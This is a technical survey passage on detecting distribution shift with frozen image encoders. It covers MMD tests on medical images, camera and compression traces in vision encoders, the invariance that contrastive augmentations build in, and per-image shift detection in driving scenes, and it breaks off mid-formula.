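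The size of the simulated shifts explains much of the variation within the MMD column. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the reference set and all of the window, then $\Delta=1-s$. Patients with additional illnesses are 10% of the reference set, adequate images 40% and women 60%, so $\Delta^2$ is 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16, and the detection rates fall in the same order. Latin American patients are 70% of the reference set, so their $\Delta^2$ is only 0.09. Asian patients are about 6%, which gives a $\Delta^2$ of 0.88, and MMD detected this shift perfectly. The larger $\Delta^2$ accounts for a good part of why rare groups are easier to detect. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens suggest a different reason, that these groups resemble images from outside the reference distribution.

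The size of the shift cannot explain why MMD missed the change in the retinal photographs but detected the one in the chest X-rays, because the retinal change was larger (from 60% women to 100%, compared with 51% to 25%). A better explanation is that a chest X-ray often shows breast tissue and differences in build, whereas human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The domain classifier did detect the retinal shift, but it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%.

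The kernel is the most likely reason MMD did poorly on image quality. For every shift, Koch and her co-authors trained a new ResNet-50 instead of using a frozen encoder. The network turned each image into 128 numbers and was trained to make the MMD between reference and window as large as possible. They think this is harder to get right than training an ordinary classifier, for which there are well-tested methods. The amount of training data matters too. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, an earlier preprint by Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), used the full training set of 78,126 images. With windows of 500, MMD then detected 94% of quality shifts, but its detection rate for sex shifts stayed at 18%.

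Their kernel also multiplied the similarity between learned features by a similarity between raw pixels, a term that MMD on frozen embeddings doesn't have. Unless training makes the pixel term very tolerant of differences, two retinal photographs with blood vessels in different positions count as dissimilar, whatever the network has learned about image quality.

Low resolution explains little of the gap between the MMD test and the domain classifier on quality shifts. Memory limits restricted the MMD test to images of 96 × 96 pixels, while the classifier used 512 × 512, but the classifier still detected 98% of quality shifts when given the smaller images. Resolution matters more for detecting shifts in patients' sex. In the preprint, with the full training set and windows of 500, the classifier's detection rate for these shifts fell from 100% to 66% when the images were shrunk.

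The preprint also includes microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, on which the earlier ranking reverses and MMD is more reliable than the output-based test. With a small trained network, MMD detected most shifts to a single hospital from about 50 images. The hospitals prepare and stain their tissue differently, which makes the shift conspicuous to a trained kernel.

None of this work tests a frozen encoder on the Californian photographs. Running the self-supervised ImageNet encoder on the same quality and sex shifts would show how much of the failure came from training a kernel on few images and how much from the subtlety of the shifts. The encoder seems likely to detect the quality shift, since such encoders readily detect scanner differences. Whether it would detect the sex shift is less certain, since even a network trained specifically to find the difference needed tens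 of thousands of examples.

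## Traces of the camera in 47 image encoders

The frozen encoders in the medical comparison readily detected scanner changes, although nobody had trained them to recognise a scanner. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar ability in encoders of ordinary photographs. They asked whether an embedding reveals which camera took a picture, with which settings, and how software later processed the file, even though people often can't see these differences.

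Of the 47 encoders tested, 24 are vision-language models (including several versions of CLIP), 11 are supervised models trained on ImageNet, and 12 are self-supervised models from the DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 families. They do not include SimCLR, the self-supervised method in the medical comparison.

### Linear probes

Their main tool was the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a kind of thermometer, which takes a reading without altering the network. For an embedding $h$, the probe computes

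$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b).$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one possible answer, such as one camera manufacturer. To score that answer, the probe multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight, sums the products, and adds a constant from $b$. The softmax function then turns the scores for all the answers into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

If the probe beats chance on new images, the embeddings contain information about the attribute. If it doesn't, the information may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly find the lion in it.

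### Compression, sharpening and resizing

To test for traces of JPEG compression, Ramos and colleagues recompressed every ImageNet training image with one of six settings and trained a probe to identify the setting. The settings were three quality levels (75, 85 and 95), each with colour stored at full or reduced resolution. They chose each image's setting at random, so the probe could not infer it from the picture's content. They ran similar tests for three strengths of sharpening, three image sizes, and four interpolation methods (formulas for computing the new pixels when resizing an image).

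Vision-language encoders did best, and some exceeded 80% accuracy on compression, sharpening and resizing. Chance is 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Several supervised encoders also scored highly, mostly ones built on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Self-supervised encoders were generally the worst. Interpolation was the hardest attribute to recover, though the best encoders were well above chance (25%).

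In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) use correlations in the training data to explain why an encoder trained to match pictures with captions retains information about an image's compression setting. In about 40 million captioned web images that came with camera data, they found that pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a trace of the lens helps a network choose the right caption.

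They tested the explanation by creating such a correlation. They assigned a JPEG setting to each ImageNet class, varied how often images of the class received it, and trained a new network on each version. With no correlation, a probe recovered the JPEG setting at close to the chance rate. As the correlation grew stronger, the probe got better at recovering the setting, and also at recovering resizing, camera make and aperture, which the experiment had not tied to the classes. The network had evidently become sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general. This is good evidence for the explanation, although it doesn't account for every difference between encoders. Self-supervised training also alters its images heavily, and the team's retraining experiment suggests that this removes some of the traces.

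### Camera make from a thin border

Researchers can recompress an image at random, but they can't randomly reassign the camera that took it. This matters because people use different cameras for different subjects. Ramos and colleagues, who built the *FlickrExif* collection for these tests, warn in its documentation that night photographs may tend to have high ISO values (high sensitivity to light). A probe could then appear to recover ISO when it only distinguishes night from day.

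FlickrExif contains 356,459 photographs from Flickr, with the camera data stored in each file. The team included at most ten pictures per photographer per month and put different photographers in the training and test sets. They also masked the central 95% of each image, which leaves a border about three pixels wide on a 224-pixel square image. With this mask, the encoders could no longer classify the main object successfully.

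Probes could sometimes identify the camera's manufacturer from the image border alone. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Probes on every vision-language encoder exceeded 20% accuracy, many exceeded 25%, and some exceeded 30%. Some supervised encoders fell below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. Accuracy rose when the team masked less of the image, which suggests that image content helps identify the camera and that the masking was necessary.

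The families had seemed to differ more in the earlier conference version, where Ramos and colleagues masked 90% of each photograph before cropping it. Differences in cropping may explain part of this. If the mask had the same shape as the photograph, it left a strip of about 2.6% of the height at the top and at the bottom. A common setting shrinks an image's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which trims about 6% from each edge, so an encoder with this setting would have received an entirely masked image. In the revised version, the team cropped first and then masked, and self-supervised encoders did best on some of the camera attributes.

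### Nearest neighbours and paired photographs

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the camera has much influence on the embedding as a whole. Ramos and colleagues therefore also measured which embeddings lie close together, without training anything. For each Flickr photograph, they found the ten nearest embeddings and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or other. If both types are equally common, about 50% should match by chance. The highest and lowest results in each family were:

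| Family | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | CLIP, 70.0% | SigLIP, 59.0% |
| Supervised | ConvNeXt, 57.1% | ViT, 53.1% |
| Self-supervised | MoCo v3, 58.3% | DINOv2, 54.1% |

CLIP stands out, but the gap between the lowest-scoring vision-language encoder and the highest-scoring self-supervised one is less than a point. The team did not mask these images, so some of the matches may reflect content, since people probably photograph more meals with a phone than with a telephoto lens.

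A second collection, PairCams, removes this doubt. It contains 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a modern smartphone and once with an older camera. The task is to match one photograph, the query, to its partner among distractors, which are pictures of other scenes. The distractors come from a different type of camera than the query in one version of the task, and from the same type in the other.

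An encoder that responded only to content would do equally well in both versions. Every encoder did worse when the distractors shared the query's camera type, and the vision-language encoders had the largest gaps. One encoder found the partner almost every time in the first version but less than 85% of the time in the second, so for more than 15% of queries the nearest embedding belonged to a different scene photographed with the same type of camera.

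Compression can have a similar effect. In one example from Ramos and colleagues, four of an image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own class when all images had the same JPEG setting. The number rose to eight when only images of its own class shared its setting, and fell to two when only images of other classes did.

### Recoverable and detectable information

Information about the camera is *recoverable* if a probe trained on labelled examples can extract it from the embeddings. It is *detectable* if a two-sample test, without labelled examples, raises an alarm when the mix of cameras changes. Information can be recoverable without being detectable because a probe can use a single direction in the embeddings, whereas MMD combines differences across all of them. For example, if an encoder divided the same coordinate of every embedding by 100, a probe could compensate by multiplying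 that coordinate's weight by 100. With a linear kernel, however, the coordinate's contribution to MMD² would fall by a factor of 10,000.

Even without such differences in scale, the other numbers add noise. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, give a formula for the loss. Let the embeddings vary equally in $d$ independent directions, and let $\Psi$ be the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. With $n$ images in each set and a false-alarm rate of 5%, MMD with a linear kernel detects the shift with a probability of about

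$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\Psi^2/\sqrt{8}-1.645\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d+n\Psi^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Directions that have nothing to do with the shift increase $d$ and leave $\Psi$ unchanged, so they lower the detection rate. Ramdas and colleagues prove that a Gaussian kernel does equally well on shifts of this kind when its width is much larger than the median distance. Their simulations suggest that this also holds at the median.

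In the conference version, most vision-language encoders allowed a probe to tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time. If the two types differ along a single direction, 70% accuracy corresponds to a $\Psi$ of about 1.05. Now compare two changes. In the first, the reference set contains no smartphone pictures and the window contains nothing else. In the second, the share of smartphone pictures rises by 20 percentage points, which reduces $\Psi$ to a fifth, or 0.21. With 500 images in each set, the approximate detection rates are:

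| Test | Every camera replaced | Smartphone share up 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| On the camera direction alone | 100% | 91% |
| MMD on 32 directions, including the camera's | 100% | 40% |
| MMD on 1,000 directions | 100% | 8% |

With 1,000 directions, MMD always detects the complete replacement but detects the partial one barely more often than it raises a false alarm. Reducing the embeddings to 32 components, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, improves detection a lot, but only if the reduction preserves the camera direction. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the table illustrates the problem and does not predict how any particular encoder would perform.

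The neighbour test is a better guide to detectability than the probe because it uses distances between whole embeddings. Some two-sample tests use the share of nearest neighbours that come from the same set. By this measure, a switch from ordinary cameras to smartphones should be much easier to detect with CLIP than with DINOv2.

One could try to gain the probe's advantage with a domain classifier, like the one tested on retinal photographs. Liu and colleagues prove that testing such a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test with a kernel built from the classifier, where the MMD is the distance between the accuracy and 50%. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) calculate how accurate the classifier must be to detect a shift. In the example of the 20-point rise, a classifier that used the right direction would be correct 54% of the time. Their formula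 gives a detection rate of about 59% with 500 held-out images and almost 100% with 5,000.

But the classifier first has to find that direction. If it learns from 250 images per set by comparing the average embeddings, noise in the 1,000 directions reduces its accuracy to about 50.3%, barely better than guessing. Ramos and colleagues' probes learned from thousands of labelled images. A hospital worried about one particular change, such as a new compression setting, can get the same benefit by recompressing its reference images in advance, training a probe to recognise the new setting, and then tracking the probe's output on each window.

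### Alarms about invisible changes

A new compression setting usually affects every image, so it resembles the complete replacement in the table more than the partial one. A monitor may therefore raise an alarm after a software update that changes the images in ways no radiologist would notice. Ramos and colleagues didn't run a two-sample test, but researchers who build image generators have seen the effect when comparing sets of images. They commonly use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of embeddings from a supervised ImageNet encoder.

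*Wuerstchen* (2023), which introduces an image generator, reports the FID between 30,000 photographs and JPEG-compressed copies of them. The FID was 0.27 at quality 95, 6.7 at quality 80 and 10.5 at quality 70. The last value is in the range of the generator's own scores, although the compressed photographs look almost the same as the originals. Mild changes in brightness and contrast, which are easier to see, had little effect on FID.

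The monitor's own software can also cause a shift. Every image has to be resized before it enters the encoder, and Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that common programming libraries do this differently. Some blur the image first to prevent jagged artefacts, while others skip this step by default, which changes the embeddings. The hospital therefore has to keep the resizing code fixed as well as the encoder, or recompute the reference embeddings whenever that code changes.

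An alarm of this kind is often harmless. Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours, with one processing setting for all the labelled images and another for the test image, as would happen after a uniform software update. Accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with matching settings. It fell much more when the setting was tied to the class, so that images of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting and images of the right class did not. A hospital could face a milder version of this problem if the clinic that sends the sickest patients also compresses its images differently. Pathology encoders carry similar traces of the hospital that prepared a tissue sample.

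Stojnić and colleagues weakened the traces without retraining the encoder by adding a linear layer after it and training that layer to make the JPEG setting hard to predict. On a supervised ResNet-50, this lowered a probe's accuracy on compression from 37% to 31%, while classification accuracy fell by only one point. The layer also lowered accuracy on camera make from 24% to 19%, although it was trained using only JPEG settings. In a monitor, a layer that prevents false alarms about compression may therefore also make the test less sensitive to a new camera, which the hospital may well want to know about.

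## What training on altered copies teaches an encoder to ignore

The self-supervised encoders that kept fewer traces of compression than CLIP learn to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of the same image. This makes the embeddings better for recognising objects, but it can also lead the network to discard information about brightness, colour and blur, which a monitor may need to track.

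### Picking out the matching copy

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the training method behind the best encoders in the medical comparison. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 images and make two altered copies of each. Every copy shows a random part of the image, enlarged to full size, with distorted colours and some blur.
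2. Pass each copy through the encoder. A ResNet-50 returns an embedding of 2,048 numbers.
3. Pass the embedding through a *projection head*, a small extra network that reduces it to 128 numbers, written $z$.
4. Score how well each copy's $z$ picks out its partner among the other 8,191 copies in the batch.
5. Adjust the encoder and the head to improve the score.

After training, the researchers throw the head away and keep the encoder.

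The score in step 4 is a loss, so lower is better. It is a version of InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. For a copy $i$ with partner $j$, it is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction, which can be read as the probability of choosing the right partner.

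Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, and a copy has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to each of 100 other copies. The probability is $e^9/(e^9+100e^5)$, or 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Suppose the partners differ only because the software brightened one of them. If the encoder stops recording brightness, their similarity rises to 1, the probability rises to 0.60, and the loss falls to 0.52. Recording brightness would lower the loss only if it helped to tell the partner from the other 100 copies, and it helps little once the software has changed brightness at random.

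Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn nothing about objects. Chen and colleagues distort the colours to prevent this. Raising the strength of the distortion from one-eighth to full increased SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Anyone who trains a self-supervised encoder to recognise objects therefore has good reason to distort colours heavily, regardless of how this affects the encoder's use in monitoring for distribution shift.

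DINO, the predecessor of the widely used DINOv2 and DINOv3, has a different loss. It trains a network to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for another altered version of the same image. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a short proof that this loss, too, favours giving both versions the same output, and therefore ignoring changes in colour and contrast. The proof concerns an ideal minimum of the loss. A network that returned the same output for every image would also give both versions the same output, so such methods need a separate safeguard against this.

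### Content and style

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, formalized this intuition as a theorem. They write an image as $x=f(c,s)$, where the *content* $c$ is everything the alterations leave unchanged and the *style* $s$ is everything they may change. This division depends only on the alterations, so if training changes brightness, brightness is style, even on an X-ray where it reveals a faulty exposure.

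An altered copy is $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. The encoder $g$ returns as many numbers as the content has, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x)).$$

The first term of the loss pulls the outputs for the copies together. The entropy term $H$ lowers the loss when the encoder spreads its outputs evenly, which prevents it from giving every image the same output. InfoNCE approximates this loss when it compares each copy with very many others. The theorem states that every smooth encoder that reaches the minimum has the form $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so its output keeps all of the content $c$ and discards the style.

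To prove this, von Kügelgen and colleagues first construct an encoder that depends only on content and spreads its outputs perfectly evenly. This encoder minimises both terms at once, so any other minimiser must also give the two copies identical outputs. If a minimiser's output depended on style anywhere, some alterations would change that output and raise the first term above zero.

If this month's pictures are darker than those in the reference set but have the same mix of content, the embeddings $h(c)$ have the same distribution in both sets, and a monitor cannot detect the change with any test on them.

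The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so an image determines its content and style exactly.
- Content and style vary continuously, and every combination of them can occur.
- The alterations never touch the content, and every style variable has some chance of changing.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoder.

The theorem allows content and style to be correlated, which earlier theorems of this kind did not. Real training meets the other conditions only roughly, so the theorem describes a tendency.

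An encoder's tendency to ignore what the alterations change can be strong. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a SimCLR-style encoder on rendered images of seven kinds of object. With large random crops as the only alteration, a regression could predict the background hue from the embedding almost perfectly ($R^2=1.00$). Adding colour distortion reduced $R^2$ to 0.01, but it also made the encoder much better at recognising the kind of object, raising that score from 0.28 to 0.97. They warn that the choice of alterations needs particular care in fields such as medical imaging.

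### Retraining with and without alterations

Experiments on photographs had already found such losses. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, trained encoders with MoCo, another contrastive method, and used a linear classifier to predict which of four orientations a picture was in. Its accuracy was 61.1%, but fell to 43.3% when random rotation was added to the training alterations. Guessing would give 25%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, varied the strength of the colour changes used in training. With stronger changes, the embeddings contained less information about an image's colours and were less useful for telling flower species apart.

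Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, compared two contrastive encoders with one trained on ImageNet labels. Their score measures how consistently an encoder's best units respond to an object as its appearance changes. The contrastive encoders scored higher than the supervised one only when something partly hid the object, which is what cropping imitates. When the colour of the light changed, all three scored above 99.6%. The score covers only the most stable units, so it doesn't measure what the others record. Still, using a supervised encoder evidently doesn't fix the insensitivity to the colour of the light. One reason, according to Lee and colleagues, is that supervised training also alters its images and gives every altered copy of an image the same label.

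The best evidence on a large encoder comes from Ramos and colleagues. They compared 47 encoders, but these differed in training data, size and design as well as in training alterations, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of any one of these. They therefore trained two versions of a CLIP-type model on YFCC15M, a collection of captioned photographs. One version used OpenCLIP's ordinary recipe, which has no heavy alterations. The other added colour changes, random greyscale and random blur, as in the training of DINOv2. They trained each version twice, once from scratch and once starting from an already trained model.

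Training on altered copies greatly reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying image processing, such as compression and sharpening. It also made processing matter much less in nearest-neighbour classification. Information about the camera and its settings declined too, but by less and not consistently.

The traces of JPEG compression faded even though none of the added alterations was JPEG compression, so the model had lost sensitivity to more than the changes it trained on. A plausible reason is that blur removes fine detail, and a network trained on blurred copies learns to rely less on any fine detail, including compression traces. This makes blind spots harder to predict, because a list of the training alterations will not contain all of them. A camera also affects a picture in coarser ways, such as in colour and exposure, which may be why camera traces survived better.

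SigLIP retains less information about attributes such as JPEG compression than other vision-language encoders, even though its training has no heavy alterations. Differences in training data could be responsible, since Stojnić and colleagues found that traces grow stronger when compression is correlated with content. Ramos and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause, partly because many training collections are private. Their retraining shows that alterations can remove traces, but an encoder may lack them for other reasons.

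### Small responses and large samples

More recent encoders also respond weakly to such changes. *Align & Invert* (2025) found that DINOv2's embeddings of 100 ImageNet pictures stayed closely aligned with its embeddings of blurred and low-resolution versions, even when the damage was obvious. *PixIE* (2026) compared several encoders on clean and poorly lit versions of the same pictures, and in the deepest layer examined, DINOv3's features changed less than those of the other encoders. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector of AI-generated pictures built on DINOv3 kept most of its accuracy after moderate blurring, resizing and compression.

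A two-sample test could still detect the change despite these results, because it compares averages over many images, and a tiny displacement becomes detectable if every embedding moves the same way. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers, each of which varies with image content with a standard deviation of 1, and darkening a picture shifts only one of them, by 0.5. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its darker version is then about 0.9999, which looks like perfect invariance.

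To find out how many images a test needs, let $a$ be the size of the shift in that one number. A test at the 5% level that looks only at this number has an 80% chance of detecting the shift with

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{a^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{a^2}$$

images in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For $a=0.5$, about 63 images per group are enough. If training on altered copies has reduced the response to a tenth of that, $a$ is 0.05 and the test needs about 6,280. With 500 images in each group, it would detect the larger shift practically every time and the smaller one about 12% of the time.

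In practice, no one knows in advance which number will shift, so a monitor has to test many at once. By the approximation from Ramdas and colleagues used earlier for cameras, MMD on 32 equally variable directions would need about 190 images to detect the larger shift and 19,000 to detect the smaller one. A hospital that reads 500 X-rays a week would take about nine months to collect 19,000. The embeddings still contain information about the smaller shift, but the monitor can't detect it in any practical amount of time. This may be why DINOv2 detects fog in driving scenes only weakly.

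### Why SimCLR still detects a new scanner

The SimCLR encoders that Roschewitz and colleagues tested were among the best at detecting a new scanner, although on this account they should be poor at it, since brightness and contrast are among the things that scanners change.

Training does not make encoders fully invariant. In a simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the theorem's prediction held well when all the variables were independent, and a regression from the encoder's output explained only 7% of the variation in style. When the style variables depended on one another, though not on content, the regression explained 37%, so the encoder must have kept some style. They also found that an encoder that outputs more numbers than the content needs uses the spare ones for style, because doing so raises the entropy. A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers, which leaves a lot of room for style.

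*CIPER* (Xu and Triesch, 2023) used a change of surroundings as the alteration, training an encoder on videos of household objects to match each object with the same object filmed elsewhere. A linear classifier could still identify the surroundings from the embeddings 97% of the time, in nine places that weren't in the encoder's training data. That figure is less striking given that a classifier reached 81% with embeddings from an untrained network with random weights. The encoder was also trained on only two sets of surroundings, which is few to learn invariance from.

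The projection head hides a further part of the loss. InfoNCE acts on the head's output $z$, but a monitor reads the embedding before the head. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to recognise, from each of the two, an alteration used in training:

| To be recognised | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way the image was rotated | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
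| Original or reduced to its edges | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The head's output contained almost no information about rotation, as the theorem predicts, but the embedding still contained a good deal. Roschewitz and colleagues ran MMD on the encoder's last layer, so their monitor benefited from information the head would have removed. It is unclear how much this helped them detect scanner changes, because Chen and colleagues tested only artificial alterations. Running MMD on the same scanner shifts before and after the head would measure the difference.

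The remaining explanation is that scanners differ in ways that the usual alterations don't imitate, so contrastive training rewards the encoder for recording the scanner. Suppose a training batch of mammograms came equally from six scanners. Both copies of an image would carry the marks of the same scanner, and five-sixths of the other images would not. An encoder that recorded only the scanner could lower its loss from 9.0, the value for random guessing among 8,191 copies, to 7.2. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* likewise describes standard contrastive methods as learning to separate the signals of different devices.

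*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) provides an indirect test of this explanation. It used a generative model to show how an X-ray or mammogram would look if another scanner had taken it, and trained encoders to match the real image with the synthetic one. Across five datasets, classifiers built on these encoders performed better on images from new scanners than those built on ordinary SimCLR or DINOv2 training. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), compared this pairing with simply adding the synthetic images to the training set, to separate the effect of pairing from that of extra data. The improvement on new scanners suggests that cropping and colour changes had not already covered the differences between scanners.

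SimCLR encoders trained on medical images detected shifts no better than those trained on photographs, possibly because the alterations had taught them to ignore differences between scanners. The result also weakens that explanation, although the study measured classification, not shift detection. The result implies that an encoder trained on such pairs should be a better basis for a diagnostic model but a worse one for a scanner monitor, which a hospital could check.

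### Ways to cover a blind spot

One remedy is to train the encoder to keep information about what the alterations change. Lee and colleagues add a second task, in which a small network uses the embeddings of two altered copies to predict how their crops and colour settings differ. It can do this only if the embeddings record those settings. On a small ResNet, this raised accuracy in classifying flowers from 59% to 72%. Xiao and colleagues gave each kind of alteration its own output head, which brought recognition of rotation back up from 43.3% to 65.2%. On rendered objects with ordinary alterations, Xu and Triesch's extra task raised the share of viewpoint variation that a regression could explain from 21% to 52%.

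Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning*, show why encoders that keep colour information are not the standard choice. They train an encoder together with a predictor, which learns to compute the embedding of a cleaner image from that of an altered one. If the predictor receives a description of the colour changes, the encoder can keep the colours and the predictor can correct them. The predictor scored about 0.8 with the description and 0 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it applied a given change. But the encoders that discarded colour did better with a simple linear classifier on top, which is a common way to rank encoders. A hospital would probably have to train an encoder that keeps colour itself, rather than download one. None of these studies ran a two-sample test, so the benefit for monitoring is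 still an inference.

The network already computes its earlier layers, so reading the embedding from one of them takes no extra work. *SEIS* (2026) measured how networks respond to geometric changes such as rotation and found that invariance increases with depth. The projection head, which is deeper still, fits this pattern. Earlier layers also contain far more numbers, mostly about local texture and edges, which adds noise that lowers a test's power. Because the measurements concern geometry, it is unclear whether the extra sensitivity of an earlier layer would outweigh this noise for changes in brightness or blur.

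A second encoder with different training helps if it misses different changes than the first does. Running two tests means halving the threshold for each to 0.025, which raises the sample needed in the earlier example only from 63 images to 76. CLIP is a good second encoder to use with DINOv2 because it learns without heavy alterations, although the hospital would also get more alarms about harmless changes in compression. Pairing two encoders trained on the same alterations, such as SimCLR and MoCo, would probably add little.

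The simplest remedy for brightness, colour and sharpness is to measure them directly. Average brightness, contrast and the amount of fine detail can be computed in a few lines of code, and no training can make these measurements insensitive. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) added colour histograms to a network's internal representation without changing its predictions, and the representation became more sensitive to colour changes. In a monitor, it is better to test such measurements separately, because they will have little influence on MMD if they are appended to an embedding of 1,000 numbers.

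Suppose a hospital runs three tests on directly measured properties, such as average brightness, alongside MMD, each at a threshold of 0.0125. If average brightness shifts by half its usual variation between images, the brightness test has an 80% chance of raising an alarm with about 90 images per group. A test using an encoder whose response to brightness had shrunk to a tenth would need thousands. Direct measurements cover only changes that somebody thought of in advance, so they can supplement the encoder but not replace it. The alterations used to train an encoder are usually public, and they are a good starting list of properties to measure.

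## Fog, rain and unfamiliar objects in driving scenes

Fog lowers contrast and hides detail across a self-driving car's whole camera image, much as the alterations in self-supervised training do, whereas a lost crate changes only a small part of it. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether frozen encoders can detect both kinds of shift. Their main reference set is the training split of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 German cities. They compared 19 encoders from four families: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO finds objects in a picture from a text description, and they used only its image encoder.

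### One image or a window

A car that enters a fog bank has to react within seconds, whereas a hospital can collect 500 X-rays before it runs a test. A test on a window of frames could also miss a single frame with a crate in it among hundreds of ordinary ones. Keser and colleagues therefore score each image separately. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test of whether a single image $x$ came from the reference distribution or a different one. A detector gives the image a familiarity score $c(x)$ and flags it if the score is below a threshold $t$.

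Their main measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. The name is confusing because a "positive" here is a familiar image. One sets $t$ so that 95% of familiar test images pass, and then counts the shifted images that pass as well:

$$P(c(x_{\text{familiar}})>t)=0.95,\qquad \mathrm{FPR95}=P(c(x_{\text{shifted}})>t).$$

FPR95 is therefore the share of shifted images that the detector misses. It is 0 for a perfect detector and 0.95 for one that guesses. Keser and colleagues also report the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random shifted one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The two measures can disagree. The familiar test images are the 500 in the Cityscapes validation set, so $t$ depends on the 25 with the lowest scores, and a few unusual images among them can change FPR95 substantially.

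Flagging 5% of familiar images is also a high rate for a car. The larger Grounding DINO encoder handled 16 images a second on a data-centre graphics processor, and at that speed a 5% rate would produce nearly one false alarm a second on average.

A detector that is poor on single images can still work well over a window of many images. Suppose FPR95 is 0.84, so the detector flags 16% of foggy images and 5% of clear ones. If an alarm goes off when the detector flags at least 6 of the 50 images in a window, it will go off for 83% of foggy windows and about 4% of clear ones. These rates assume that the 50 images are independent. Successive video frames show almost the same scene, so 50 of them contain much less information than 50 independent images.

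In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) combined 14 scores from an ImageNet classifier to detect photographs of objects it had never learned to classify. They used the same scores to test single photographs and windows, which are groups of photographs tested together. The AUROC was 0.930 for single photographs and 0.957 for windows of three, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each window's scores with those of 1,000 reference images. With windows of eight, the method perfectly separated windows containing only unfamiliar objects from ordinary ones. Windows with only a few unfamiliar photographs are harder to detect.

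### Turning an embedding into a score

Keser and colleagues tried five detectors on each encoder's embeddings:

- the average cosine similarity to all the reference embeddings;
- the cosine similarity to their mean, which is faster to compute;
- a *one-class support vector machine*, which learns a boundary with most reference embeddings on one side;
- a *Gaussian mixture*, which models the density of the reference embeddings as a sum of bell-shaped clouds;
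- a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that learns to reshape the reference embeddings into one standard bell-shaped cloud.

The last two can detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two numbers in an embedding each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are equally far from the mean. But the reference set contains many embeddings like the first and practically none like the second, which is about 14 standard deviations from the mean along its own direction. A detector that measures only distance from the mean treats the two alike, while a Gaussian fitted to both numbers together gives the second a far lower density.

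A flow can fit more complicated shapes. If $g$ is the reshaping function, the density of an embedding $f$ is

$$p(f)=\mathcal N(g(f)\mid 0,I)\,\lvert\det J_g(f)\rvert,$$

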